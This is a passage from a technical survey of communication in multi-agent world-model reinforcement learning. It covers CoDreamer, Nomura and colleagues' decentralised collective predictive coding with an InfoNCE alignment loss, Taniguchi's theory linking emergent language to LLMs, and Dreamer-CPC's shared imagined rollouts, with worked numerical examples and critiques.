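The attention block also needs much more computation in large teams. If every agent runs the full calculation itself, each one compares $n^2$ pairs per layer, or 225 for 15 agents. Each agent could instead calculate only its own row of 15 pairs, but then the agents would have to exchange intermediate results at every layer.

### Separate messages for the model and the policy

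MAMBA uses the same message for every purpose. Toledo and Prorok separated two purposes in CoDreamer, which adds communication to IDreamer at two levels. Messages between the world models improve predictions, and only the world model's loss trains them. Messages between the actor and critic networks help the agents choose actions, and reward in imagined rollouts trains them.

Both levels use graph neural networks. Each agent is a point linked to every agent within a certain distance, and each layer combines an agent's features with a weighted average of its neighbours'. With several layers, information can travel further than one link. In the world model, the graph layers feed the recurrent state and the predictions of reward and episode end, while the reconstruction of the agent's own observation stays independent.

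Imagined rollouts need a graph of which agents can exchange messages. CoDreamer doesn't predict positions well enough to update this graph, so it keeps the graph fixed from the start of imagination. Toledo and Prorok argue that the agents that matter most over the next few steps are those already nearby. The approximation can fail when agents move quickly. Suppose two agents can communicate within 5 cells of each other and start 10 cells apart, each moving one cell per step towards the other. In the real environment they come within range after three steps, but in a 15-step imagined rollout they never exchange a message. Linking all agents in imagination would avoid this, but the policy would then learn to rely on messages that it can't receive in the real environment.

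Toledo and Prorok compared CoDreamer, IDreamer and IPPO after 500,000 steps in two sets of tasks. The first set came from VMAS, a simulator of simple robots that receive lists of numbers as observations. Its three tasks involved flocking, covering targets and steering a weight along a corridor. The second set was four Melting Pot games with image observations, two or four agents and a single shared reward.

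On VMAS, CoDreamer scored highest, but its confidence intervals overlapped with IDreamer's, and it learned more slowly at first. Toledo and Prorok describe the improvement as relatively marginal. On Melting Pot, CoDreamer was clearly better than IDreamer, with no overlap between their intervals. IPPO learned almost nothing there in so few steps.

Daycare, one of the Melting Pot games, shows why messages might matter. A parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, but a child can pick only from shrubs and eats only one kind of fruit, which varies from episode to episode. The parent has to find out which kind the child wants. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it leaves the game for 100 steps, and the parent earns nothing in that time.

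Toledo and Prorok also ran CoDreamer with only one level of messages at a time.

| | Messages in the world model only | Messages in the policy only |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Estimate Game | much better than IDreamer | worse than IDreamer |
| VMAS | worse than IDreamer | about the same as IDreamer |
| Melting Pot | better than IDreamer, close to both levels together | better than IDreamer |

In the Estimate Game, an independent model can't predict the rewards, so a policy trained inside it learns from wrong outcomes, and messages between policies don't correct this. With an accurate model, even policies that exchange no messages do well. On VMAS, where the agents affect one another little, sharing information between models didn't help much, and the extra communication layers mostly made learning harder.

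### Deciding what to send while acting

These systems ask different things of an agent after training.

| System | What agents send while acting | What each agent runs while acting |
|---|---|---|
| MARIE | Nothing | The tokeniser and a small policy |
| MATWM | Nothing | Its own world model, the teammate predictor and the policy |
| MA-JEPA | Nothing | Its own world model and the policy |
| MAMBA | 160 bits a step, plus the action if teammates can't see it | Its own world model, the attention block and the policy |
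| CoDreamer | Vectors of real numbers, for the model and for the policy | Its own world model and the policy, both with graph layers |

The choice depends most on how much the agents need information that only their teammates have. Pooling in training can teach an agent what its own observations imply about the rest of the team, but it can't supply facts those observations carry no information about. In CatchApple, nothing the catcher sees depends on where the object will land, so MARIE's training would only give it a better sense of the odds. MATWM's catcher might learn to predict the watcher's action perfectly, but this wouldn't help because the watcher stands still wherever the object will land.

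Before choosing, a builder can test whether sharing in training is enough. In a simulator, the builder logs what every agent sees, then trains a network to predict, from one agent's history, the facts that agent's best action depends on. If the network predicts them well, sharing in training is probably enough. If it does no better than guessing, the agent needs a message from the others.

*Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options using similar networks. Its system reconstructs the simulator's hidden state but doesn't predict what happens next, so it isn't a full world model. In both versions, agents exchange messages during training. In one, the policy reads the messages and still needs them after training. In the other, each agent learns to use its own observation to reproduce both the hidden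 state and the message it would have received, and then acts without messages.

On ten tasks with simulated cars and robots, the version without messages scored highest in seven and the version with messages in three. Lee and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra representation that the message-free version learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of messages. When they added more cars to an intersection, the version with messages did better. Both versions succeeded about 99% of the time with four cars, but with 48 cars the version with messages succeeded 91.0% of the time and the other 86.6%. That gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but an advantage for messages makes sense here, because each car in a crowd sees a smaller share of what matters.

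Messages also take up bandwidth. With 20 agents and ten decisions a second, MAMBA's broadcasts add up to 32,000 bits a second. Wi-Fi carries that easily, but a slow acoustic link under water may not. In a simple traffic simulation, Lee and colleagues found that limiting bandwidth made agents that depended on messages 10–30% less successful. Sending messages only to neighbours, as MAMBA does in Flatland, helps if distant agents don't matter.

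Message delay affects MAMBA and CoDreamer differently. MAMBA uses latent states from the previous step, so the network has a full step to deliver them. CoDreamer's policy needs its neighbours' current states to choose an action, so the exchange has to finish within the step. If the agents decide every 100 milliseconds and a message takes 60 to arrive, CoDreamer has 40 milliseconds left for all its computation. If a message takes 120 milliseconds, CoDreamer can't run as designed, and MAMBA would have to train with messages that are two steps old.

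## Aligning messages between separately trained models

MAMBA's agents can use one another's latent states because they train together. Two RSSMs trained separately from different random weights will store the same fact in different places, so neither can interpret a raw latent state from the other. Lin and colleagues left each receiver to learn every sender's private code. Nomura and colleagues instead train two agents towards a shared code that both can send and read, although neither agent ever sees the other's observations or latent state.

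### One message for two models

The derivation starts from an ideal system in which agents A and B share a single message $m_t$. The whole latent state of agent $i$ is $u^i_t = (h^i_t, z^i_t)$. The ideal system adds two things to a pair of RSSMs.

1. A joint encoder infers the message from both latent states: $m_t \sim q(m_t \mid u^A_t, u^B_t)$.
2. Each agent's memory takes in the previous message: $h^i_t = f(h^i_{t-1}, z^i_{t-1}, a^i_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$.

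Each RSSM otherwise works as before, except that it predicts no rewards, because the task has none. The training loss is the collective free energy, which is the variational free energy of the pair as a whole:

$$F = \sum_t \Big[ \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \Big( -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln p(o^i_t \mid u^i_t)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z^i_t \mid h^i_t, o^i_t) \,\|\, p(z^i_t \mid h^i_t)\right] \Big) + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(m_{t-1} \mid u^A_{t-1}, u^B_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(m_{t-1})\right] \Big]$$

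The inner sum is each agent's own free energy. The last term penalizes the message according to how far the inferred message departs from what the group would have expected beforehand. In Yoshida and Taniguchi's MARL-CPC, each agent had its own message and its own penalty. Nomura and colleagues start from the single shared message of the general CPC theory, so the two agents share one penalty.

Neither agent can calculate that last term, because the joint encoder takes both $u^A$ and $u^B$ as input and each agent has only its own. If B sent its full latent state at every step, the agents would no longer be separate, and A would still have to learn to interpret it.

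### Making the message term local

Nomura and colleagues give each agent its own estimate of the shared message, $m^A_t$ or $m^B_t$, and approximate the joint encoder by multiplying the two estimates:

$$q(m_t \mid u^A_t, u^B_t) \approx C \; q^A(m_t \mid u^A_t)\; q^B(m_t \mid u^B_t)$$

$C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a product of experts. The messages are Gaussian, so multiplying them adds their precisions, as with the two noisy position readings. The product is exact only if the experts' evidence is independent. In the ideal system it isn't, because the previous message went into both agents' memories.

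An earlier experiment weakly supports choosing a product of experts. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) recounts how researchers compared ways of fusing one agent's senses before it learned to name objects with a partner. The product of experts consistently gave more useful latent spaces than mixtures, which average the experts' beliefs. The support is weak because one agent's senses feed a single network that trains as a whole, unlike messages from two agents.

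The prior $p(m_t)$ gets the same treatment, so each agent now needs a prior of its own. Nomura and colleagues set it to the other agent's posterior:

$$p(m^A_t) := q(m^B_t \mid u^B_t), \qquad p(m^B_t) := q(m^A_t \mid u^A_t)$$

The prior for A's message is the distribution of messages B would send. A's share of the message term is therefore $\mathrm{KL}[q(m^A_t \mid u^A_t) \,\|\, q(m^B_t \mid u^B_t)]$, which penalizes disagreement. If both messages were single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty would be 2 nats for means 1 apart and 0.5 nats for means 0.5 apart.

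The two substitutions are not quite consistent with each other. The product of the swapped priors is $q^B q^A$, which is also the approximate posterior, so the divergence between them is zero whatever the agents believe. The loss still penalizes disagreement only because it treats $m^A$ and $m^B$ as two separate variables that ought to match. B's posterior is also not strictly a prior, because it depends on what B has just observed. The result is a sensible penalty for disagreement, but it no longer bounds the probability of the observations under the ideal model.

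The penalty also has a useless solution, because two agents that always send (0, 0) agree perfectly. A can't calculate the penalty anyway, because A would need the mean and variance of B's belief and receives only a message that B sampled from that belief.

### Telling the true pair from false ones

Both problems go away with InfoNCE, a loss that needs only sampled messages. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it to learn features of speech, images and text. (Their method shares its initials with collective predictive coding but is a different thing.) Agent A gets $N$ of B's messages. One comes from the same moment as A's own message, and the others come from other moments. The loss is low when A's message singles out the right one:

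$$\mathcal{L}^A_{\text{NCE},t} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \ln \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(m^A_t, m^B_t)\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(m^A_t, m^B_{(k)})\right)} \right], \qquad \mathrm{sim}(m, m') = -\frac{\|m - m'\|^2}{\tau}$$

Here $m^B_{(1)}, \dots, m^B_{(N)}$ are the candidates, including the true one, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Nomura and colleagues set to 2. Their denominator uses an average instead of a sum, which changes the loss only by a constant. Their printed formula also omits the exponential, which implementations should restore because the formula as printed would push matching messages apart.

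Suppose A's message is (0, 0). B's message from the same moment is (1, 0), and its messages from two other moments are (2, 0) and (0, 3).

| B's message | Squared distance from A's | Similarity | Exponential | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), true | 1 | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.805 |
| (2, 0), false | 4 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| (0, 3), false | 9 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.805 \approx 0.22$. If both agents always sent the same message, every share would be one third and the loss would be $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the loss now penalizes this useless solution.

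The loss depends on relative distance, so when there are few false messages, it can increase as A's message gets closer to the true one. If A moved its message to (0.5, 0), halfway towards the true one, the loss would rise to 0.32, because the message would also be closer to (2, 0). With many false messages spread out on all sides, the loss is lowest when A's message is close to B's true one.

Using more candidates also lets the loss guarantee more shared information between the two messages. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the mutual information between the messages (how much one reveals about the other) is at least $\ln N - \mathcal{L}$. With three candidates, an average loss of 0.22 would guarantee at least 0.88 nats. The guarantee can never exceed $\ln N$, which is 1.10 nats (about 1.6 bits) for three candidates. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation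 Learning* (2021) points out that the bound is loose whenever the true figure is larger than $\ln N$.

The source of the false examples also matters. In van den Oord's speech experiments, a simple classifier used the learned features to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. It was right 65.5% of the time when the false examples came from the same speaker, but only 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers and never from the current recording, presumably because the network could often reject a false example by the voice alone. Similarly, if two agents trained with false messages that all came from other episodes, a code identifying the episode would be enough to reject them, even if it didn't describe the current moment.

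The true pairs also depend on both agents being able to identify which messages refer to the same moment, so the agents need synchronised clocks during training.

A deeper limit is that the method extracts only what two signals have in common, which van den Oord and colleagues present as a virtue. A fact that only one agent could know has no counterpart in the other's messages, so it can't help to match them. In CatchApple, nothing the catcher sees depends on the object's column, so this loss wouldn't train the watcher to mention the column unless the catcher's model had already incorporated the watcher's earlier messages. Any pressure to include it would have to come from the watcher's own prediction error.

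Each agent minimises a loss that it can calculate alone from its own data and the messages it receives:

$$F^i = \sum_t \left( \mathcal{L}^i_{\text{pred},t} + 0.01\, \mathcal{L}^i_{\text{KL},t} + 0.005\, \mathcal{L}^i_{\text{NCE},t} \right)$$

### Keeping whichever message explains the past

After training, A and B may have different estimates of what the shared message should be. Nomura and colleagues have each agent choose one of the two estimates instead of multiplying them.

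1. The agent stores its last 10 actions and its last 11 observations. From these it infers a sequence of latent states and a sequence of 10 messages.
2. The agents exchange their message sequences.
3. Each agent reconstructs its own stored observations twice, once with its own message sequence and once with the other's, and calculates its free energy each time.
4. It keeps the sequence with the lower free energy. Its policy then reads its current latent state and the last message in that sequence.

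Suppose agents A and B are following a point along a curve that crosses itself. A senses only the horizontal position, and B senses the vertical position. The point has just passed a crossing, and A's messages place it on the wrong branch, where it would be drifting right, but A's last few readings drift left. B's messages place it on the correct branch. When A reconstructs its readings from B's messages, the fit is better than with its own, say with a free energy of 24 nats instead of 31, so A switches to B's sequence.

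The naming game uses a similar test, but its listener sometimes accepts a name that explains its observation worse. Nomura's agents always choose the sequence that fits better, so each ends up with the message that best fits its own history.

The rule doesn't reward an agent for learning about things that haven't affected its own observations. The catcher in CatchApple would reconstruct its past equally well with either sequence, because the object's column doesn't affect what it sees until it is too late. An agent keeps its own message in a tie, so the catcher would ignore the watcher. The rule works when the agents' observations are different views of the same thing, since a good message then improves predictions of what the receiver has already seen.

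It also uses four times as much bandwidth as MAMBA. Each agent sends ten messages per step, and each message is a pair of 32-bit real numbers, for a total of 640 bits. Much of that repeats from one step to the next, so a builder could probably cut it.

### Drawing a star together

Nomura and colleagues tested the system on a drawing task. Two agents move a point P around a plane to trace a star-shaped hypotrochoid, a looping curve like one drawn by a pen in a small wheel that rolls around the inside of a larger ring. Each agent controls P's speed along one of two diagonal axes, so each agent's actions affect both coordinates.

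Agent A senses P's horizontal coordinate in full but sorts its vertical coordinate into a limited number of bins. Agent B does the reverse. With infinitely many bins, both agents see both coordinates in full. With eight bins, A knows which of eight bands P is in vertically. With one bin, A sees only the horizontal coordinate and B only the vertical one. The sensors also add noise.

For each of five settings (infinite, 8, 6, 2 and 1 bins), the team generated 2,000 expert demonstrations, each going once round the star in 200 steps. The policies learned to copy the expert through behavioural cloning, with the squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's as the loss. The networks were tiny, with 32 numbers of memory per agent and a random latent part of four variables with four values each.

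There were three versions of the pair.

- The decentralised pair is the method described above.
- The connected pair uses the joint encoder, which reads both agents' latent states, and has no InfoNCE term.
- The silent pair consists of two independent world models. This is the no-communication control.

The baseline was a single agent that saw everything. Each version had three training runs with different random seeds, and each run drew 100 test curves, with P starting from a random position. The score was the maximum cross-correlation between the drawn curve and the ideal one, which is the best match found by sliding one along the other in time. A pair that drew the right shape slightly late was therefore not penalized.

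With infinite bins, all three versions scored about as well as the baseline. With any finite number, the connected pair coordinated best, followed by the decentralised pair and then the silent pair. The decentralised pair's lead over the silent pair grew as the number of bins fell, as one would expect if the agents were making up for each other's missing information.

Nomura and colleagues also ran the trained decentralised agents with the exchange switched off, so each relied on messages it inferred by itself. The exchange clearly helped only with one bin. With two or more, it helped slightly in most cases, but by less than the variation between runs. So at two to eight bins, most of the lead over the silent pair probably came from training, when the alignment loss taught each agent to infer some of what the other was sensing. Inferring this is fairly easy because the demonstrations all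 trace the same star. An agent that remembers how the horizontal coordinate has been changing can often work out the vertical one. In effect, the decentralised pair did much of its pooling before it started to act, as MARIE does, though it pooled sampled messages and not observations.

### Do the messages mirror the world?

Nomura and colleagues also measured how well the messages reflected P's true position. A message is a point in a plane that the agents invented, so a message of (2, 1) need not correspond to a position of (2, 1). Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing the distances between messages with the distances between positions. According to *Representational geometry*, the advantage is that researchers don't have to work out which element of one representation corresponds to which element of the other.

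For each test episode, the analysis goes like this.

1. Calculate the distance between P's positions at every pair of time steps. An episode of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs.
2. Do the same for the messages.
3. Rank both lists of distances from smallest to largest and calculate the correlation between the ranks.

Suppose P is at positions 0, 1 and 3 along a line at three moments. The distances between the first and second, first and third, and second and third positions are 1, 3 and 2. If the messages for those moments are at 5, 5.5 and 8, the corresponding distances are 0.5, 3 and 2.5. These have the same order from smallest to largest, so the score is 1. If the messages are at 0, 4 and 1, the distances are 4, 1 and 3. The order is reversed, so the score is −1. A code that rotates, mirrors or enlarges the true map still scores 1, because the order of the distances doesn't change.

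The decentralised pair's messages matched P's path better than the other two versions' messages did. In one example with six bins, both agents' messages moved through almost the same points at each step and traced a path resembling the star. Nomura and colleagues conclude that being unable to look inside each other's models pushes agents towards more meaningful symbols.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the connected pair has a joint encoder and also lacks InfoNCE. InfoNCE trains messages from different moments to lie further apart than messages from the same moment. RSA scores are based on distances, so the loss could have raised the score directly. The connected pair's loss trained messages only to help its two world models predict, without favouring any particular spacing. Testing a connected pair with InfoNCE, or a decentralised pair without it, would show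 which difference mattered.

### Why better messages drew worse curves

The pair with the more faithful messages coordinated less well. Nomura and colleagues suggest that cloning was the cause. Their policies never experienced a failure in training, so they got no feedback on how to use the messages. Takayama and colleagues point to the same lack of feedback and train their own agents with reward instead.

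This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The connected pair's policies were also cloned, so cloning explains the ranking only if it hurt the decentralised pair more, which it may have. A cloned policy is reliable near the situations in its demonstrations, but small errors carry it away from them. The connected agents read the same message, so after an error they still share an estimate of where P is. The decentralised agents can keep different sequences and so steer P using different estimates.

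The simpler explanation is that the connected pair had better information. Its encoder combined both latent states at every step, whereas each decentralised agent had to pick one sequence or the other. RSA measures whether the messages are arranged like the world, but well-arranged messages can still lack the detail an agent needs for its next move. Training all three versions with reinforcement learning and checking whether the gap closes could separate these explanations.

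These results come from two agents, one curve and three seeds, with two numbers per observation. With three agents, "the other agent's posterior" could refer to either of two distributions. A loss for every pair would require 3 comparisons for 3 agents and 190 for 20. Nomura and colleagues leave larger groups and richer observations to future work.

### From two agents to a language

Tadahiro Taniguchi, a co-author of the drawing study, has proposed a much larger application. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) speculated that a whole society minimises its free energy by developing language. In *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, Taniguchi then developed this idea into a theory of how symbols emerge. In *Beyond Individuals* (2025), he still treated the view that language is a collectively formed representation as a hypothesis.

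In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi and colleagues extend the theory to large language models (LLMs), and their argument has two halves. In the first, society acts as an encoder. Each person has an internal world model, built from their own senses and actions. People talk, and their talking amounts to a joint inference of the kind in Nomura's ideal model, with language as the shared message $m$ and a collective free energy of the same form. A sentence is then a sample from

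$$m \sim q\left(m \mid \{o^i_{1:T}, a^i_{1:T}\}_{i=1}^{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is now everybody who contributes to the language. Taniguchi and colleagues call a body of text a "fossil record" of this inference.

In the second half, the LLM acts as a decoder. It learns the distribution $p(m)$ by learning to predict text. To do that well, they argue, it must develop internal states that are arranged like the human states behind the text. It recovers the relations between concepts, but not anybody's particular experience. This would explain how a system without a body can know so much about the physical world.

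Taniguchi and colleagues cite several findings that fit their theory. Arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies (London − UK + France ≈ Paris), researchers have found representations of space and time inside LLMs, and models trained on text and models trained on images tend towards similar internal structure. But we would expect all of these simply because people write about the world, so text contains a great deal of information about it. None of the findings tests the theory's further claim that language emerged as an efficient joint inference. The idea that sentences are samples of what a society has inferred is also hard to reconcile with fiction, advertising and lies. Taniguchi and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't fully cover how people use language in context, and that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited.

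### What small experiments show about the first half

Drawing a star shows that two separately trained models can arrive at a common code that reflects more of the world than either sensor captures. That is one mechanism the theory needs, but we can infer little from it about languages with thousands of speakers, an open vocabulary, grammar and children who have to learn them.

The naming experiments come closer. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, try to explain where the shared variable comes from in the first place, by starting with two people who look at the same object. Their internal states depend on each other because they have a common cause, and the strength of the link is

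$$V(z^A, z^B) = \ln \frac{p(z^A, z^B)}{p(z^A)\, p(z^B)}$$

Suppose objects come in two equally common kinds, and each agent recognises the kind correctly 90% of the time. Both agents perceive kind 1 with probability $0.5 \times (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41$, whereas for two unconnected agents the probability would be 0.25, so $V = \ln 1.64 \approx 0.49$. If they perceive different kinds, $V = \ln(0.09/0.25) \approx -1.02$. The collective free energy subtracts $V$, so it is lower when the agents' perceptions are compatible, without a designer adding a bonus for agreement. If the world divides into categories, the category is a natural candidate for the shared word. Treating the agents' states as independent once the category is known gives the CPC model, but loses any finer detail that they share.

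In their image experiment, two agents saw ten scanned objects from different camera angles and played the naming game. Three controls used the same frozen image features: agents that accepted every proposed name, agents that didn't communicate, and a central algorithm that saw both sides. Over ten seeds, the agents playing the naming game sorted the images by object more accurately than either of the first two controls and used the same word for the same object more often. The central algorithm produced more agreement on words than the naming game, but the tests found no difference in how well the two sorted the images.

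The acceptance test lowered the total of the free energy terms that involve words. Agents that accepted everything had a lower term for the words themselves (1.95 nats, against 2.27 with the test), but their categories fitted their own perceptions worse (22.84 against 21.54).

These results cover only the images the agents trained on, with no new objects. Taniguchi and colleagues say they do not prove that naming games converge in general or explain how language arose historically. In a simpler world, agents communicating in random pairs from groups of up to 16 also did better than agents that did not communicate, but every agent started with labels taken from one agent's clustering, which gave the group much of its common code in advance.

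*Generative Emergent Communication*, by Taniguchi and colleagues, cites a 2023 experiment by Okumura and colleagues in which the naming game's acceptance rule predicted fairly well when people would accept a partner's name for something. The paper leaves open whether ordinary conversation performs the same kind of inference as the game.

Active inference is a theory that agents perceive and act to minimise free energy. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) proves that a group of specially designed active inference agents performs sampling-based inference as a whole, but this equivalence is "very fragile" and breaks after simple changes to the agents or to how they interact. The naming game may be similarly fragile, since its proof depends on a particular acceptance rule and the agents that accepted everything did worse. People don't follow such a rule exactly.

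*An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) raises a different objection to models of this type, which is that their designers often build in the group-level mind from the start. This applies to Nomura's derivation, which assumes a shared message. The 2026 argument from a common object partly answers the objection, but it still assumes how the world is divided into categories. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests a way to avoid this, by starting from a group's actual behaviour and working out which generative model would describe it. Applying the same approach to conversation could show that no shared model fits.

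### Does predicting text recover the world?

The second half of the theory assumes that if a model predicts text well, its internal states are arranged like human ones. This doesn't necessarily follow, because different hidden structures can produce the same text.

Two examples refute the general claim that accurate prediction requires the right internal structure. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the use of such models in economics, describes a sequence model that learned from the turns in 12.6 million New York taxi rides. It predicted the next turn very accurately, but the street map researchers reconstructed from it looked nothing like Manhattan. A similar model predicted planetary orbits without learning Newtonian mechanics. Neither model learned from human language, so Taniguchi and colleagues could still reply that a list of turns is raw behaviour, whereas text is written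 by people who already understood the streets.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tests language models more directly, by comparing how people and models anchor abstract concepts. It reports that the models rely too heavily on associations between words, while people draw more on experience, and that larger instruction-tuned models were no closer to people. But inside two Gemma 3 models, some features tracked the human dimensions, in some cases more closely than the models' own answers did. So a model may contain part of the human structure without showing it in its answers. The comparison can't separate the effects of learning from text and of later training.

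Other critics accept much of the theory but dispute what to call the result. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that humans put the world into language, and argues that LLMs therefore avoid the problem of connecting symbols to things rather than solve it. This fits the modest version of the theory, in which an LLM inherits structure that people worked out. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that the training text comes from conversations between people who had common ground (a shared understanding of what they were talking about and why), while an LLM has neither common ground nor a world model.

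*Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that language is a self-contained universe of texts, that meaning comes almost entirely from relations between words, and that an LLM's success is what one would expect from a good model of text. If so, language contains no collective world model for an LLM to recover. The resemblance between models trained on text and models trained on images is harder to explain on this account, since the image models never saw the text.

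An experiment with artificial agents could test the decoding step in a world whose structure is fully known. A researcher would train a small language model only on the agents' messages, then use RSA to compare its internal states with the world the agents had seen. The agents would need to send strings of discrete symbols about a changing world. Nomura's messages are unsuitable because they are already coordinates in a plane, so the distances between them can be measured directly. The single names in the image experiment are also unsuitable, because one word per object gives a language model no sequences to predict.

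## Training policies in imagined play with messages

Dreamer-CPC, Takayama and colleagues' system, also links separately trained world models through a learned code. Unlike Nomura's agents, which copied an expert, its agents learn from reward in imagination. They imagine together and keep exchanging messages as they do.

### Two messages at every step

Each agent has its own RSSM, as in DreamerV3, and a small recurrent network called the message module. The module's memory $\xi^i$ summarises the messages that the agents have exchanged. At every step an agent produces a predicted message from that memory alone, and an inferred message that also draws on what the agent has just seen. The predicted message corresponds to the RSSM's prior and the inferred message to its posterior. We write $\hat{\mathbf{m}}_t$ for all the agents' predicted messages and $\mathbf{m}_t$ for all their inferred ones.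 A step then goes like this:

1. The message module takes in the previous step's inferred messages: $\xi^i_t = g(\xi^i_{t-1}, \mathbf{m}_{t-1})$.
2. It predicts the agent's next message, $\hat m^i_t \sim p(m^i_t \mid \xi^i_t)$, and the agents exchange these predictions.
3. The predicted messages enter the state update: $h^i_t = f(h^i_{t-1}, z^i_{t-1}, a^i_{t-1}, \hat{\mathbf{m}}_t)$.
4. The posterior infers the random part from the new observation: $z^i_t \sim q(z^i_t \mid h^i_t, o^i_t)$.
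5. The agent infers its actual message, $m^i_t \sim q(m^i_t \mid \xi^i_t, h^i_t, z^i_t)$, and the agents exchange these too.
6. The model reconstructs the observation from $(h^i_t, z^i_t, \mathbf{m}_t)$. It predicts the reward and the continuation flag from $(h^i_t, z^i_t)$ alone.

Each agent treats its teammates' messages as constants when it trains, so its errors adjust only its own networks.

The policy reads $h$ and $z$ but not the messages, so the information in them reaches it one step late. When the watcher in CatchApple sees the object in column 5, it sends an inferred message at once, but the catcher has already computed the state it acts on. The sighting enters the catcher's memory at the next step, through the predicted messages. This delay does little harm when the world is predictable, as it is for a falling object.

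It is less obvious why the watcher's messages should describe the object. In the static method of Yoshida and Taniguchi, an agent had to reconstruct its observation from the messages alone, so its own message had to be informative. In Dreamer-CPC, the reconstruction also uses $z$, which the agent inferred from the same observation, so the message adds little. The sender's message module gets its gradient from small improvements in the sender's own reconstructions and predictions. The results below show that useful codes emerge, but the objective doesn't guarantee them.

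The receiver learns what the messages mean by predicting its own future. The catcher sees the object's column after each attempt, so it can learn which messages precede which column. In Observer, the moving agent sees only its own position, so it must learn the messages' meaning by predicting its reward.

### The loss

Each agent minimises five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}^i = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \left( 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + 0.001 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{m-dyn}} + 0.0001 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{m-rep}} \right)$$

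The first three are DreamerV3's, except that the reconstruction inside $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ now also reads the messages. The other two do for messages what $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ do for latent states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{m-dyn}} = \max\left(0.5, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_m) \,\|\, p_m]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{m-rep}} = \max\left(0.5, \mathrm{KL}[q_m \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_m)]\right)$$

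Here $q_m$ is the distribution of the inferred message and $p_m$ is the distribution of the predicted message. Without the weights and floors, the negative loss would be a lower bound on the log-probability of the agent's own observations, rewards and continuation flags, with the teammates' messages taken as given.

With these weights, an informative message adds very little to the loss. Suppose the agent picks one of 20 symbols with certainty and the module had predicted all 20 with equal probability. The divergence is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, which adds 0.0033 to the loss after weighting. If the message raised the probability of a correct reconstruction from 99% to 99.5%, it would lower the loss by 0.005, which is more than the divergence adds.

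### Imagining together

Unlike a DreamerV3 agent, a Dreamer-CPC agent can't imagine alone, because its state update needs the other agents' messages. The agents therefore imagine each step together, and they must all start from the same recorded moment for the messages to make sense.

1. Each agent updates its message module and sends its predicted message.
2. Each agent updates $h$ from the predicted messages, and its prior supplies $z$.
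3. Each agent infers a message from this imagined state and sends it.
4. Each policy picks an action from $(h, z)$, and the predictors supply the reward and the continuation flag.

After the last step, each agent trains its policy and critic on its own imagined rewards, as in DreamerV3. The watcher gets no reward and has only one action, so it learns nothing from this training, but the catcher can't imagine a falling object without the watcher.

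Every teammate takes part in this procedure with its current policy and code, which is an advantage over MATWM, where each agent imagines separately and interacts only with predictions of its teammates. In Dreamer-CPC, the agents' imagined futures can still contradict each other, since each agent draws its own $z$ and only the messages connect these futures. If the watcher imagines an object landing in column 6 but the catcher's model decodes the message incorrectly, the catcher may imagine a reward for standing in column 3.

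### The channel during training

Training in Dreamer-CPC counts as decentralised because the agents share no parameters, gradients, rewards or observations. But they need a working communication channel at every replayed and imagined step, as well as when they act.

Takayama and colleagues don't give the length of their imagined futures, but DreamerV3's usual settings allow a rough estimate of how much the agents communicate during training. With those settings, each update covers 1,024 replayed steps and 15,360 imagined ones, a total of 16,384. In the larger of the two message formats they tested, a message is four symbols with five options each, or $4 \log_2 5 \approx 9.3$ bits. Each agent sends two messages a step, so it sends about 304,000 bits, or 38 kilobytes, per update. If the agents make one update for every 32 real steps, as DreamerV3 does in Minecraft, training takes 512 times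 as many messages as acting.

The agents exchange little data, but they may spend a long time waiting for it. They can process all the sequences in a batch in parallel, but each step has to wait for the one before it and needs two exchanges. With 64 replayed steps in a sequence, followed by 15 imagined ones, each update takes $2 \times (64 + 15) = 158$ exchanges. If each exchange takes 60 milliseconds, the agents spend about 9.5 seconds per update waiting. The delay doesn't matter for agents in one data centre, but it would for robots that learn in the field over a slow radio link.

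An agent could avoid the exchanges by keeping a copy of its teammate's model. The model has about 3 million 32-bit parameters, so one copy is 96 million bits, as much as the messages for 315 updates. The copy would also go out of date as the teammate learned, and the training would no longer be decentralised.

Other researchers avoid messages altogether. Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaMind* that simulating messages in imagination adds computation and can make the imagined future drift further from reality. Their agents instead infer their teammates' goals and beliefs from behaviour. Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes a similar design in *Dreaming of Others* that gives teammates their own part of the latent state, but reports no experiments. Neither approach could help the catcher, for the same reason that MATWM's teammate predictor couldn't.

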